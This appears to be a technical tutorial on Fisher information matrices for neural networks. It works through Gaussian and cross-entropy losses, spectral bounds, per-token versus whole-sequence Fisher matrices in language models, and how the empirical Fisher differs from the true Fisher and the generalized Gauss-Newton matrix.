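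The two-point example shows the difference if u becomes a second trainable weight, shared by both inputs. At θ = 0 and u = 0, the Hessian of the average loss has diagonal entries 2.5 and 6.5 and off-diagonal entries 5.5, so its eigenvalues are about 10.35 and −1.35. The GGN formula would give this same Hessian, because both outputs are linear in the weights. The Fisher at this point is diag(2.5, 0.5). At the best fit, where θ = 2.2 and σ² = 0.9, the Hessian and the Fisher are both diag(2.78, 0.5).

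### Training with a predicted variance

Predicting the variance can make training harder. The gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to μ is (y − μ)/σ², so a large predicted variance shrinks the gradient that would correct the mean. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025) notes that a network may predict a high variance to account for poor predictions of the mean instead of improving them.

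Multiplying by the inverse of F_R removes this effect at the outputs, because the component for the mean becomes y − μ for any σ. *Randomized Advantage Transformation (RAT)* (2026), which develops natural gradients for reinforcement learning, does the same calculation with log σ as the second parameter. There, the inverse Fisher cancels the 1/σ² in the first component and halves the second.

Natural parameters are another proposed remedy. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* compares squared error with two losses that include a predicted variance, one in the usual parameters and one in natural parameters. The loss in the usual parameters gave more accurate results than squared error. Natural parameters added stability, but this could reduce accuracy when the data had no noise. A parameterization that makes the GGN well defined is therefore not always the best one for training.

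Chen, Bayrooti and Morad (2026), in *Learning Mixture Density via Natural Gradient Expectation Maximization*, apply the Gaussian F_R to networks that output a mixture of Gaussians. The Fisher of a mixture has no closed form, so they use the Fisher for the case where one also observes which Gaussian produced each target. This matrix has a block for each Gaussian, equal to diag(1/σ², 2/σ²) times that Gaussian's mixture weight, and one more block for the mixture weights.

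Chen and colleagues multiply the gradient at the outputs by the inverse of this matrix and then backpropagate the result. This doesn't require a P × P matrix, but it is not the full natural gradient, which would also account for how the weights interact through J. They report convergence up to ten times faster than with the ordinary gradient, with almost no extra computation.

The full weight-space matrix appears in work by Moslemi, Liang and Shahbaba (2026), in *SCOPE Before You Sample*, on Bayesian regression with networks that predict μ and σ. Exploring all plausible weights by random sampling is slow, so they sample thoroughly in only a few directions, chosen for their effect on the boundary of the prediction region. To compare directions, they need to know how far the data allow the weights to move along each one. For this they use

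(n/S) Σᵢ [ ∇μᵢ∇μᵢᵀ/σᵢ² + 2∇σᵢ∇σᵢᵀ/σᵢ² ] + 16 I,

where n is the number of training examples, the sum runs over S of them (at most 512), and 16 is the inverse variance of the prior. The first part is n times an estimate of the true Fisher. Each example adds at most 2 to its rank, so the rank is at most 1,024, while the networks in the main benchmarks have between 264 and 4,933 weights. In the larger networks, many directions therefore get their curvature from the prior alone.

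On six standard regression data sets, the method's median running time was 89 seconds, compared with 1,171 seconds for sampling in all directions. Across these and two simulations, the median difference in test negative log-likelihood was 0.002. These results are for the whole method, so they don't show how much the Fisher contributed. For a simulation with a mixture likelihood, Moslemi and colleagues switched to the empirical Fisher.

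## What does the matrix look like for cross-entropy?

For cross-entropy, F_R depends on the predicted probabilities, so a classifier's Fisher matrix changes with its confidence as well as with its Jacobian.

For a classifier with C classes and logits f, the softmax probabilities are

πᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ).

The log-likelihood of class y is therefore

log p(y | f) = f_y − log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ).

### Two derivations of F_R

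Let e_y be the one-hot vector for class y, with a 1 in position y and 0 elsewhere. The gradient of f_y with respect to the logits is e_y, and the gradient of log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ) is π. Hence

g(y) = e_y − π, and s(y) = Jᵀ(e_y − π).

When y comes from the model, class i occurs with probability πᵢ. The mean of e_y is then π, so g has mean zero. The matrix e_y e_yᵀ has a single 1 on its diagonal, in position y, so its mean is diag(π), the diagonal matrix of the probabilities. The covariance is

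F_R = E[(e_y − π)(e_y − π)ᵀ] = diag(π) − ππᵀ.

Its diagonal entries are πᵢ(1 − πᵢ). Its off-diagonal entries are −πᵢπⱼ, which are negative because only one class can occur at a time.

The same matrix comes from second derivatives, because F_R = ∇²A(f), with A(f) = log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ) for logits. The gradient of A is π, and differentiating the softmax again gives

∂πᵢ/∂fⱼ = πᵢ(1 − πᵢ) if i = j, and −πᵢπⱼ otherwise.

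Soen and Sun state the general rule: with natural parameters, F_R is the covariance of the statistics T(y), which for a classifier is the covariance of the one-hot vector. The full matrix is

F = (1/N) Σₙ Jₙᵀ (diag(πₙ) − πₙπₙᵀ) Jₙ.

Like the squared-error Fisher, it contains no targets.

### A three-class example

For the earlier three-class prediction, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the gradient e_y − π is

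- (0.3, −0.2, −0.1) for class 1;
- (−0.7, 0.8, −0.1) for class 2;
- (−0.7, −0.2, 0.9) for class 3.

F_R averages the outer products of these vectors, with weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Its top left entry, for example, is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.49 + 0.1 × 0.49 = 0.21. The whole matrix is

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Class 1 | 0.21 | −0.14 | −0.07 |
| Class 2 | −0.14 | 0.16 | −0.02 |
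| Class 3 | −0.07 | −0.02 | 0.09 |

The trace is Σπᵢ(1 − πᵢ) = 1 − Σπᵢ², the probability that two independent draws from the model give different classes. In the example, the trace is 0.46 and the eigenvalues are about 0.334, 0.126 and 0.

For a change δ in the logits, the squared length is

δᵀF_Rδ = Σπᵢδᵢ² − (Σπᵢδᵢ)²,

which is the variance of δ_y when y comes from the model. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, use this variance to penalize changes to a language model's internal activations according to how much they alter its predictions. In the three-class example, F_R and the identity matrix, which is F_R for squared error, give very different lengths:

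| Change in the logits | Squared length under F_R | Squared length under the identity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.21 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 0.09 | 2 |
| (1, −1, 0) | 0.65 | 2 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 3 |

Raising the logits of the two most likely classes together changes the distribution only slightly, because the added probability can come only from the remaining class, which has 0.1. Raising one and lowering the other changes the distribution most.

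Half the squared length approximates the KL divergence. If the first logit rises by 0.1, the approximation is 0.00105 and the exact divergence is 0.00104. If it rises by 1, the approximation is 0.105 and the exact divergence is 0.090. The approximation is accurate only for small changes because F_R changes as the logits change, whereas with squared error it was exact for any change in the outputs.

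### The null direction

Adding the same constant to every logit multiplies each exp(fᵢ) by the same factor, which cancels in the softmax. This change has zero length because the variance of a constant is zero. Every softmax probability is positive, so the variance of δ_y is zero only if all the entries of δ are equal. The null space of F_R is therefore one-dimensional, and F_R has rank C − 1.

This lowers the maximum rank of F from NC to N(C − 1). With 50,000 training examples and ten classes, the limit is 450,000 instead of 500,000.

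The null direction in the logits also creates null directions in the weights. Suppose the last layer computes Wh + b from 512 hidden units h. Adding the same vector to every row of W, or the same number to every entry of b, shifts all of an input's logits by the same amount. F therefore has at least 513 independent directions of zero length in this layer, however large the training set is. With squared error on the raw outputs, these changes would alter the predictions and generally have positive length.

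With two classes of probability π and 1 − π, the diagonal entries of F_R are π(1 − π) and the off-diagonal entries are −π(1 − π). The eigenvalues are 0 and 2π(1 − π). Many two-class networks output only the log-odds η = f₁ − f₂. F_R is then the single number π(1 − π), as for the coin, and has no null direction. The two-logit and log-odds versions give the same F for the weights, because ∇η is the difference between the gradients of the two logits.

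Some networks predict labels that can occur together, such as the objects in a photograph, and treat each label as an independent yes-or-no outcome. F_R is then a diagonal matrix with entries πᵢ(1 − πᵢ). It has no null direction, because raising every logit makes every label more likely.

### How F_R changes with confidence

F_R tends to zero as one probability approaches 1:

| Probabilities | Trace | Largest eigenvalue |
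| --- | --- | --- |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| (0.495, 0.495, 0.01) | 0.510 | 0.495 |
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.460 | 0.334 |
| (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.039 | 0.029 |
| (0.998, 0.001, 0.001) | 0.0040 | 0.0030 |

The trace is largest for a uniform prediction, where it equals 1 − 1/C. The largest eigenvalue comes closest to its limit of ½ when the probability is split evenly between two classes. A uniform prediction over 1,000 classes has a trace of 0.999, which is the sum of 999 eigenvalues of 0.001 each. With squared error and unit variance, every eigenvalue is 1 for any prediction.

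The model f = θx with inputs 1 and 2 shows the effect on F. With squared error, F was 2.5 at every θ. If f is the log-odds of a two-class network instead, then

F = ½ [π₁(1 − π₁) + 4π₂(1 − π₂)],

where π₁ and π₂ are the probabilities at the two inputs. This is 0.625 at θ = 0, 0.088 at θ = 2 and 0.0034 at θ = 5. The relative weight of the two inputs also changes. At θ = 0 the input x = 2 contributes four times as much as x = 1, because its Jacobian is twice as large. At θ = 5 it contributes about one thirty-seventh as much, because the network is more confident there. In a trained classifier, F can therefore depend mostly on a minority of inputs about which the network is still unsure.

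F_R is equally small for a confident mistake and a confident correct prediction, but the gradient is much larger for the mistake. A natural-gradient step taken directly in the logits is a d that solves F_R d = e_y − π. F_R has no inverse, but d = e_y/π_y is a solution, and the others differ from it by a constant added to every logit. This step raises the logit of the correct class by 1/π_y, which is 5 if class 2 is correct in the three-class example and 1,000 if the correct class has a probability of 0.001. Raising the logit by about 6.9 would be enough to bring that probability of 0.001 to ½. When F has no inverse, people add a multiple of the identity to it, which also limits such steps.

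### Bounds on the spectrum

The eigenvalues of F_R have no simple formula when there are more than a few classes. Sun (2026), in *Deterministic Bounds and Random Estimates of Metric Tensors on Neuromanifolds*, bounds them and extends the bounds to the full matrix. Sun calls the small space of output distributions, where F_R measures distance, the classifier's "core space".

The smallest eigenvalue is 0 and the sum of the eigenvalues is 1 − Σπᵢ². The largest eigenvalue λ is

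- at least the largest πᵢ(1 − πᵢ), the second-largest probability, and (1 − Σπᵢ²)/(C − 1);
- at most the largest probability, twice the largest πᵢ(1 − πᵢ), and 1 − Σπᵢ².

In the three-class example, the lower bounds are 0.21, 0.2 and 0.23, and the upper bounds are 0.7, 0.42 and 0.46. So λ lies between 0.23 and 0.42, and its actual value is 0.334. The earlier upper bound by Soen and Sun, which used only the largest probability and the trace, would be 0.46.

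Because F_R is symmetric, its largest eigenvalue is at least as large as any diagonal entry. It is also at least the average of the C − 1 eigenvalues that can be positive, and it cannot exceed the trace, because no eigenvalue is negative. The bound 2πᵢ(1 − πᵢ) comes from Gershgorin's theorem, which implies that no eigenvalue exceeds the largest row sum of absolute values. In row i, the diagonal entry is πᵢ(1 − πᵢ), and the absolute values of the off-diagonal entries add up to the same amount. The bounds that use a single probability come from comparing the eigenvalues of F_R with those of diag(π).

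Sun reports that the bounds were tight in numerical simulations. They always determine λ to within a factor of two, because the largest πᵢ(1 − πᵢ) is a lower bound and twice that number is an upper bound. For a confident network, the bounds are close together in absolute terms but not relative to λ. For example, for the probabilities (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the bounds are 0.0197 and 0.0392, and λ is 0.0294.

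### Bounds on the full matrix

For two symmetric matrices, A ⪯ B means that vᵀAv ≤ vᵀBv for every vector v. Let λₙ be the largest eigenvalue of F_R for input n, and qₙ the corresponding eigenvector of length 1. With averages in place of sums, Sun's bounds are

(1/N) Σₙ λₙ JₙᵀqₙqₙᵀJₙ ⪯ F ⪯ (1/N) Σₙ Jₙᵀ diag(πₙ) Jₙ.

The lower bound keeps one eigenvector of F_R per input. Including more eigenvectors tightens the bound, and with C − 1 per input it equals F. The upper bound leaves out the term −ππᵀ.

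These imply bounds on the trace:

(1/N) Σₙ λₙσₙ² ≤ tr F ≤ (1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ πₙᵢ‖∇fₙᵢ‖²,

where σₙ is the smallest singular value of Jₙ and ∇fₙᵢ is the gradient of the i-th logit with respect to the weights. If the last layer has a separate bias for each logit, Jₙ contains an identity matrix, so σₙ is at least 1. The trace of F is then at least the average of λₙ.

As the predictions become confident, F_R shrinks toward zero but diag(π) does not, because its trace is always 1. For π = (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the trace of F_R is only 0.039, so the upper bound diag(π) can be far too high for a well-trained classifier. The error of the lower bound goes to zero, but not necessarily as a fraction of F_R. In the same example, a lower bound that uses one eigenvector omits an eigenvalue of 0.01, about a quarter of the trace of F_R. The fraction stays near a quarter if the two small probabilities remain equal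 as they shrink.

Sun compared random estimates of both bounds with the exact Fisher diagonal on 8,192 inputs per task, using the relative error averaged over all weights. For RoBERTa, a language network already trained on a three-class task, the error was 8.36 for the upper bound and 0.11 for the bound with one eigenvector. For an image network with an untrained final layer for 100 classes, the error was 0.11 for the upper bound and 0.97 for the bound with one eigenvector. One would expect this if the untrained layer's predictions were nearly uniform, because a single eigenvector would then account for only about 1/99 of the trace. The errors also include noise from the random estimates.

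### Language models

A language model is a classifier that makes a prediction at every position in a text. Its input is the text so far, called the prefix, and its classes are the tokens in its vocabulary, which are words or pieces of words. The training loss is the cross-entropy at the token that actually comes next.

*Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (2026) notes that the prefixes in pretraining come from the training corpus, not from text the model has generated. The usual Fisher matrix for a language model uses the same prefixes. Each position counts as one input xₙ, and y is a next token drawn from the model. If the training text is "The cat sat on the mat", the matrix averages over every token the model could predict after "The cat sat on the". The prefix at the following position contains "mat", however likely the other tokens were.

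*Complete-SVD*, a paper on compressing language models, compares this per-token Fisher with a method that measures changes in the logits by squared distance. The two differ only in the middle matrix, which is diag(π) − ππᵀ for the Fisher and the identity for squared distance. Adding 1 to every logit changes no prediction. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, this change has a squared length of zero under F_R but 32,000 under the identity.

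*Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (2024) builds a penalty from the per-token matrix to help a model retain its first language while it learns a second. The matrix is computed on prefixes from first-language text, with the expectation taken over the next symbol under the model's distribution.

For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, F_R has about a billion entries, but we only need to store the vector π to multiply by F_R, because the product F_Rδ has entries πᵢ(δᵢ − Σⱼπⱼδⱼ). Most of the computation for F goes into combining F_R with the Jacobian over such a large vocabulary.

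Because the training loss and the per-token Fisher use the same prefixes, the Fisher equals the GGN, as it does for any other classifier. Its scale depends on the loss function's reduction setting. Dangel and colleagues point out that PyTorch's CrossEntropyLoss, when applied to sequences, averages by default over all positions in all sequences. With the "sum" option, the matrix for 8 sequences of 1,000 tokens is 8,000 times as large. Unlike MSELoss, CrossEntropyLoss doesn't introduce an extra factor of two.

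### The Fisher matrix of whole generated sequences

A language model also defines a distribution over whole texts. Given a prompt x, the probability of a response y₁, …, y_T is the product of its next-token probabilities, so the response's score is the sum of the token scores, s₁ + … + s_T. The Fisher matrix of this distribution is the expected outer product of that sum with itself, over entire responses sampled from the model.

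Expanding the outer product gives terms for single positions and cross terms for pairs of positions. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, show why the cross terms vanish for the diagonal entries, and the argument works for the whole matrix. Take positions u < t. Once the prefix at t is fixed, the earlier score s_u is fixed too, while s_t still has mean zero because the model draws the next token. Hence E[s_u s_tᵀ] = 0, and

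F_seq = E[ Σₜ F(prefix at t) ],

where F(prefix) = Jᵀ(diag(π) − ππᵀ)J is the per-token matrix for one prefix. The cross terms cancel only on average, not in each response.

The formula at each position is the same as before, but the prefixes now come from the model. F_seq is also a sum over positions rather than an average, so it grows with the length of the response. If the model reproduced the distribution of the training text exactly, and the texts had the same length, the two matrices would differ only in scale.

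A vocabulary of two tokens, a and b, shows what the prefixes change. Suppose that a model writes two tokens and that its three parameters are the log-odds of a at the start, after a and after b, with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. If half the training texts begin with b, the diagonals, both summed over the two positions, are

| Parameter | Prefixes from the training text | Prefixes from the model |
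| --- | --- | --- |
| Log-odds at the start | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Log-odds after a | 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 | 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 |
| Log-odds after b | 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.08 | 0.1 × 0.16 = 0.016 |

The entry for the predictions after b is five times as large with training prefixes as with prefixes the model writes, because the model rarely writes b first. The per-token matrix measures how much a change in the weights alters the predictions on existing text, while F_seq measures how much it alters the distribution of text the model writes. F_seq is therefore relevant to reinforcement learning on a model's own responses.

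*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) uses the whole-sequence interpretation to track the trace of the Fisher while a small transformer trains, on the grounds that a language model is about sequences rather than single tokens. This requires sampling new text from the model at every checkpoint. The trace roughly followed that of the Hessian but was noisier. The Fisher estimates used 30 text samples and 5 random vectors, against 100 and 50 for the Hessian, so the extra noise may not have come only from sampling from the model.

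A small change to the model has little effect on its prefixes. Entesari and colleagues add a vector to the model's hidden state just before the output layer at each position. They compute the Fisher matrix with respect to this vector once, on text from the unmodified model. They prove that using the modified model's prefixes instead would change the matrix by at most a constant times the total length of the vectors added at earlier positions. The constant grows with the square root of the vocabulary size. The bound applies only to two versions of one model, so it does not limit the difference between a model's own text and its training corpus.

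Zhang and colleagues also measured the diagonal on text generated by the language model Qwen3-1.7B-Base. For one parameter and one prefix, the diagonal entry is the variance of the derivative of the next token's logit with respect to that parameter, where the next token is drawn from the model. The average over all parameters was 22 × 10⁻⁶. It rose to 141 × 10⁻⁶ when every token in the vocabulary was given equal weight, so the ratio of the first average to the second was 0.16. After 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the ratio was 0.04.

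They conclude that likely next tokens respond similarly to a change in a parameter. But the ratio could also be low just because the model is confident. The variance is half the expected squared difference between two independent draws, and this difference is zero whenever both draws give the same token. If the derivatives were unrelated to the probabilities, the ratio at a given prefix would be about 1 − Σπᵢ², the trace of F_R. A model that gives one token a probability of 0.9 at most positions would then have a ratio below 0.2, even if its likely tokens responded no more similarly than any others.

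## Why do the observed targets give a different matrix?

For both standard losses, the true Fisher contains no observed targets, because it averages over every target that the model could produce. Many programs instead reuse the gradients from training, which do depend on the targets in the data set. The result is the empirical Fisher,

EF(θ) = (1/N) Σₙ s(yₙ) s(yₙ)ᵀ,

where yₙ is the observed target for input xₙ. The score s(yₙ) is minus the training gradient for that example. The sign cancels in the outer product, so EF is the average outer product of each example's gradient with itself.

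Writing the score as Jᵀg(y) puts both matrices in the same form. The Jacobians are identical, and only the m × m matrix between them changes:

| | Middle matrix | Squared error, σ² = 1 | Cross-entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True Fisher | E[g(y) g(y)ᵀ], y from the model | I | diag(π) − ππᵀ |
| Empirical Fisher | g(yₙ) g(yₙ)ᵀ | (yₙ − f)(yₙ − f)ᵀ | (e_y − π)(e_y − π)ᵀ, with y = yₙ |

Martens notes two advantages of the empirical Fisher: it takes almost no extra computation when a program already computes the gradient, and it is defined even for losses with no obvious probability model.

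### Why it is not a Monte Carlo estimate

A Monte Carlo estimate of the true Fisher with one sample per input draws a target from p(y | xₙ, θ) for each xₙ and averages the outer products of the scores at these targets. This average is the sampled Fisher, an unbiased estimate of F. Dangel and colleagues call the gradients at such targets "would-be" gradients, because the labels are hypothetical. The formula for EF has the same form, but it uses the observed targets, which are not drawn from p(y | xₙ, θ).

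Training targets, such as a person's label for a photograph or an instrument's measurement, don't depend on the network. Changing θ changes the distribution of the sampled targets but leaves the training targets the same. Kunstner and colleagues therefore warn that, despite its name, the empirical Fisher is not an empirical estimate of the Fisher.

More data does not remove the difference. In the earlier coin example, the model gave heads a probability of 0.8, but the coin was fair. After a million tosses of the coin, the mean squared score is still close to 0.34, while the Fisher information is 0.16. A million tosses simulated from the model would give a value close to 0.16. *Fishers for Free?* (2025), a paper on estimating the Fisher diagonal from statistics that optimizers already store, notes that the estimator is unbiased with labels sampled from the model and biased with the labels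 in the data.

### Squared error: the residuals become weights

For a network with one output and assumed noise variance σ², the score is Jᵀ(y − f)/σ². With the residual rₙ = fₙ − yₙ,

EF = (1/N) Σₙ (rₙ²/σ⁴) JₙᵀJₙ, whereas F = (1/N) Σₙ (1/σ²) JₙᵀJₙ.

An example with a large error counts heavily in EF, and one that the network fits exactly does not count at all. In F, both have the same weight.

With several outputs and a noise covariance Σ, the middle matrix of the empirical Fisher is Σ⁻¹r rᵀΣ⁻¹. The same expression appears partway through the derivation of the true Fisher in the physics paper *Learning Spin Hamiltonians from Interacting Magnon Spectra* (2026). Taking the expectation under the model, a step the empirical Fisher omits, then reduces it to Σ⁻¹.

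The model f = θx with data points (1, 1) and (2, 5) and σ² = 1 gives these values:

| θ | Residuals | F | EF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −1 and −5 | 2.5 | 50.5 |
| 1 | 0 and −3 | 2.5 | 18 |
| 2.2 (best fit) | 1.2 and −0.6 | 2.5 | 1.44 |
| 2.5 | 1.5 and 0 | 2.5 | 1.125 |

At θ = 1, for example, EF is (1² × 0² + 2² × 3²)/2 = 18. F equals the curvature of the loss throughout, while EF is far above the curvature at first and later falls below it.

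The two inputs also contribute to F and EF in different proportions. In F, the point at x = 2 always contributes four times as much as the point at x = 1. In EF, the point at x = 2 contributes the whole matrix at θ = 1, half of it at θ = 2.2 and nothing at θ = 2.5. Multiplying EF by a constant cannot correct these proportions.

In the two-weight ReLU network with x = 1, y = 4 and both weights equal to 1, the residual is −3, so every entry of EF is 9, while every entry of F is 1. A target of 400 would raise each entry of EF to 159,201.

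EF also responds differently from F to the scale of the loss. With σ² = 0.1 in the two-point example, F rises from 2.5 to 25, but EF at the best fit rises from 1.44 to 144. EF is then larger than F, although the data and the fitted line are the same. Leaving out the factor ½ in the squared error doubles F but quadruples EF. A constant factor in the loss therefore does not cancel when EF replaces F in the natural gradient, and doubling the loss halves the step.

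### What the residual weights are on average

Suppose that the targets at an input have variance τ² around their true mean, and that the network's output differs from that mean by b. For a newly drawn target, the expected squared residual is τ² + b², so the expected weight on JᵀJ is

(τ² + b²)/σ⁴.

The true Fisher has the weight 1/σ² here, which equals EF's expected weight when b = 0 and τ² = σ². With σ² = 1 and τ² = 0.25, EF's expected weight is 0.25 if the network predicts the mean perfectly and 9.25 if its prediction is off by 3. EF combines the real noise in the data with the network's error, and a single squared residual is not enough to separate them.

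For several outputs, τ² becomes the true covariance matrix of the targets and b² becomes b bᵀ. The formula assumes that the target was not used to choose θ. A flexible network can fit noisy training targets exactly, which makes EF zero whatever τ² is.

### Squaring before or after adding

Optimizers such as Adam keep a running average of squared gradients, but they usually square the gradient of a whole batch. EF instead takes the outer product of each example's gradient, then averages. *Fishers for Free?* describes a "joint" Fisher that treats all the labels in a batch as one random variable. Its empirical version adds the examples' gradients first, then takes the outer product of the sum.

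When targets are drawn from the model, squaring the scores before or after adding them gives the same result on average, because the scores of different examples are independent and have mean zero, so their cross terms vanish in expectation. With observed targets, the cross terms remain. In the two-point example at θ = 2.2, the scores are −1.2 and 1.2. Squaring each score and averaging gives 1.44, but adding the scores, squaring the sum and dividing by 2 gives 0. At θ = 0, the scores are 1 and 10, and the two results are 50.5 and 11²/2 = 60.5. *Fishers for Free?* therefore treats the standard and the joint empirical Fisher as two different biased approximations of the same matrix.

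### Cross-entropy: one direction for each example

For a classifier, the middle matrix of EF is the outer product of e_y − π with itself, where y is the observed class. Its trace is the squared length of that vector. In the three-class example with π = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the trace is

- 0.14 if the label is class 1;
- 1.14 if the label is class 2;
- 1.34 if the label is class 3.

Averaging these with weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 gives 0.46, the trace of F_R. No single label gives that value, and other weights generally give a different average.

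The matrices also differ in how many directions of logit change they measure. For a change δ in the logits, EF gives the squared length (δ_y − Σⱼπⱼδⱼ)², the square of the first-order change in the log-probability of the observed class. *Complete-SVD* describes this as penalizing a single direction among all possible logit changes. For a language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, F_R has rank 31,999 at each position, while the corresponding matrix in EF has rank 1.

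In the three-class example, δ = (0, 1, −2) moves probability from class 3 to class 2 and leaves the probability of class 1 unchanged to first order. If the label is class 1, the squared length of δ under EF is 0. Under F_R it is 0.6, because the predictions for the other two classes have changed.

*Complete-SVD* derives EF by approximating the model's distribution with a point mass on the correct label, on the grounds that this label is important for the loss. The substitution changes only the distribution that weights the average, and the score still contains the model's original probabilities π. If we used the point mass in the score too, F_R would become diag(e_y) − e_y e_yᵀ, which is zero. EF combines two distributions, so it is not the Fisher matrix of either.

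### The expected matrix under the true class probabilities

Let q be the true class probabilities at an input, which may differ from the model's π. Since the mean of e_y is now q and the mean of e_y e_yᵀ is diag(q),

E[(e_y − π)(e_y − π)ᵀ] = diag(q) − qπᵀ − πqᵀ + ππᵀ.

Adding and subtracting qqᵀ gives

diag(q) − qqᵀ + (q − π)(q − π)ᵀ.

The first part, diag(q) − qqᵀ, is the covariance of the real labels. The remaining outer product comes from the error in the predicted probabilities. The sum has the same structure as τ² + b² for squared error. If q = π, the error term is zero and the covariance equals F_R.

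With π = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) throughout, the traces are:

| True probabilities q | Covariance of the labels | Prediction error | Expected trace of the EF middle matrix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.46 | 0 | 0.46 |
| (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.185 | 0.065 | 0.25 |
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.68 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1.34 | 1.34 |

The expected trace of EF is smaller than that of F when the network is underconfident in class 1, and larger when it is overconfident. A wrong prediction therefore does not always make EF larger than F. *Towards Guided Descent* identifies early training and poor calibration as the cases where the two matrices can differ most.

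F and EF can also differ greatly late in training. Consider a two-class network with one log-odds output that gives the labelled class a probability of 0.99 on 999 examples and 0.01 on one example, perhaps because its label is wrong. If all the Jacobians are equal, each example contributes 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 to F. In EF, each of the 999 examples contributes 0.01² = 0.0001, and the remaining example contributes 0.99² ≈ 0.98. That one example makes up about 91% of EF but a thousandth of F, and EF is about a ninth as large as F.

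An example's contribution to EF is at most 1/π_y times its contribution to F, where π_y is the model's probability for the observed class. This is because the contribution to F includes the outer product for the observed class, multiplied by π_y, and its other terms are never negative. For the mistake above, the ratio is 99 and the limit is 100.

### Rank and missing directions

EF is a sum of N outer products, so its rank is at most N. With 50,000 training examples and ten classes, the limit is 50,000, compared with 450,000 for F. Martens notes that the lower rank can make EF easier to work with, for example when computing its diagonal or its blocks.

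Any direction v that has zero length under F also has zero length under EF, because vᵀFv = 0 implies that vᵀs(y) is zero for every target with positive probability or density under the model, including the observed one. A direction can have zero length under EF but not under F, even when the network has only one output and both ranks have the same upper limit.

To see this, add an intercept to the two-point example, so that f = θ₁ + θ₂x, and set θ₁ = 0 and θ₂ = 1. The residuals are 0 and −3, and the matrices are

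| | First row | Second row |
| --- | --- | --- |
| F | 1, 1.5 | 1.5, 2.5 |
| EF | 4.5, 9 | 9, 18 |

Raising the intercept by 2 and lowering the slope by 1 changes the prediction at x = 1 from 1 to 2 and leaves the prediction at x = 2 unchanged. This direction has a squared length of 0.5 under F but 0 under EF, because the network fits the first point exactly and that point therefore contributes nothing to EF. At θ₁ = −3 and θ₂ = 4, the line passes through both points, so EF is the zero matrix, while F is the same as before.

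For a small change v in the weights, half of vᵀFv approximates the average KL divergence between the old and new output distributions. To first order, vᵀEFv is the average squared change in the log-likelihood of the observed targets. This can be zero when the predictions have changed and large when they have barely changed, so EF does not measure how far a change in the weights moves the output distribution.

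### Is the empirical Fisher a generalized Gauss-Newton matrix?

One defence of EF does not rely on its resemblance to F. Kunstner and colleagues attribute it to Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal's *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016). It uses the freedom to choose where the network ends and the loss begins. Let the "network" output a single number b = p(yₙ | xₙ, θ), the probability or density of the observed target, and let the loss be −log b. This loss is convex, and its second derivative is 1/b². The GGN formula then gives

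∇p (1/p²) ∇pᵀ = s(yₙ) s(yₙ)ᵀ

for each example, and the average is EF. The earlier softmax example, in which the GGN became the squared score, is a special case. The construction works for any differentiable likelihood, including the Gaussian one behind squared error.

Kunstner and colleagues accept the algebra but reject the conclusion that EF must approximate the Hessian well. For squared error with σ² = 1, b is exp(−½(y − f)²) up to a constant, so the loss is the logarithm of an exponential, and the two functions undo each other. The split keeps the curvature of the logarithm but discards that of the exponential.

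The size of the discarded part follows from the earlier identity for ∇² log p:

H = EF − (1/N) Σₙ ∇²p(yₙ | xₙ, θ) / p(yₙ | xₙ, θ).

The last term, which EF discards, has expectation zero under the model, but at the observed targets it can be as large as the Hessian. Martens gives an example with one weight, f = θ, and a single target of 0. The loss is ½θ², so its second derivative is 1. F is also 1, but EF is θ², which leaves 1 − θ² for the last term. At θ = 3, EF is 9 and the last term is −8. At the minimum, θ = 0, EF is 0 and the last term accounts for all the curvature.

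The Gauss-Newton approximation is meant to discard a part that shrinks with the residuals, and this does the opposite. In the general formula, the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output takes the place of the residual. For −log b that derivative is −1/b, and since b is a probability and so at most 1, the derivative's magnitude is always at least 1, however well the network fits the data.

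Kunstner and colleagues propose amending the definition of the GGN to exclude such cases. In addition to a convex loss, they require that, for each example, the network can produce an output at which the derivative of the loss is zero. The weights that do so can differ between examples. Squared error meets this condition if the network can output the target, but the −log b split fails it.

Taken literally, however, the condition also excludes the standard split for cross-entropy. The derivative with respect to the logits is π − e_y, which is never zero at finite logits because softmax probabilities are never exactly 0 or 1. If the condition required only that the derivative can come arbitrarily close to zero, the logits would qualify and −log b would still fail.

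For cross-entropy, the argument from small residuals must also account for F shrinking as the network becomes confident. Logistic regression allows a clean comparison because its Hessian equals F exactly. For an example with input x whose correct class has probability 0.99, the factor multiplying xxᵀ is 0.0099 in F and 0.0001 in EF. Both factors approach zero as the fit improves, but the one in EF does so much faster, so the relative error of EF approaches 100%.

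### What the names refer to

Part of the confusion comes from the term "empirical Fisher", which has two meanings. Statisticians who follow Amari call the true Fisher "empirical" because its inputs are a finite sample. In machine learning, the term usually means that the targets are observed too. Kunstner and colleagues consider the statistical usage more accurate but adopt the machine-learning one because their readers know it.

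The clash has led to at least one misattribution. *Towards Guided Descent* cites Park and colleagues (2000) for the matrix with observed labels. But according to Martens, Park and colleagues used the training inputs and took the expectation over the model's distribution of targets, which gives the matrix called the true Fisher here.

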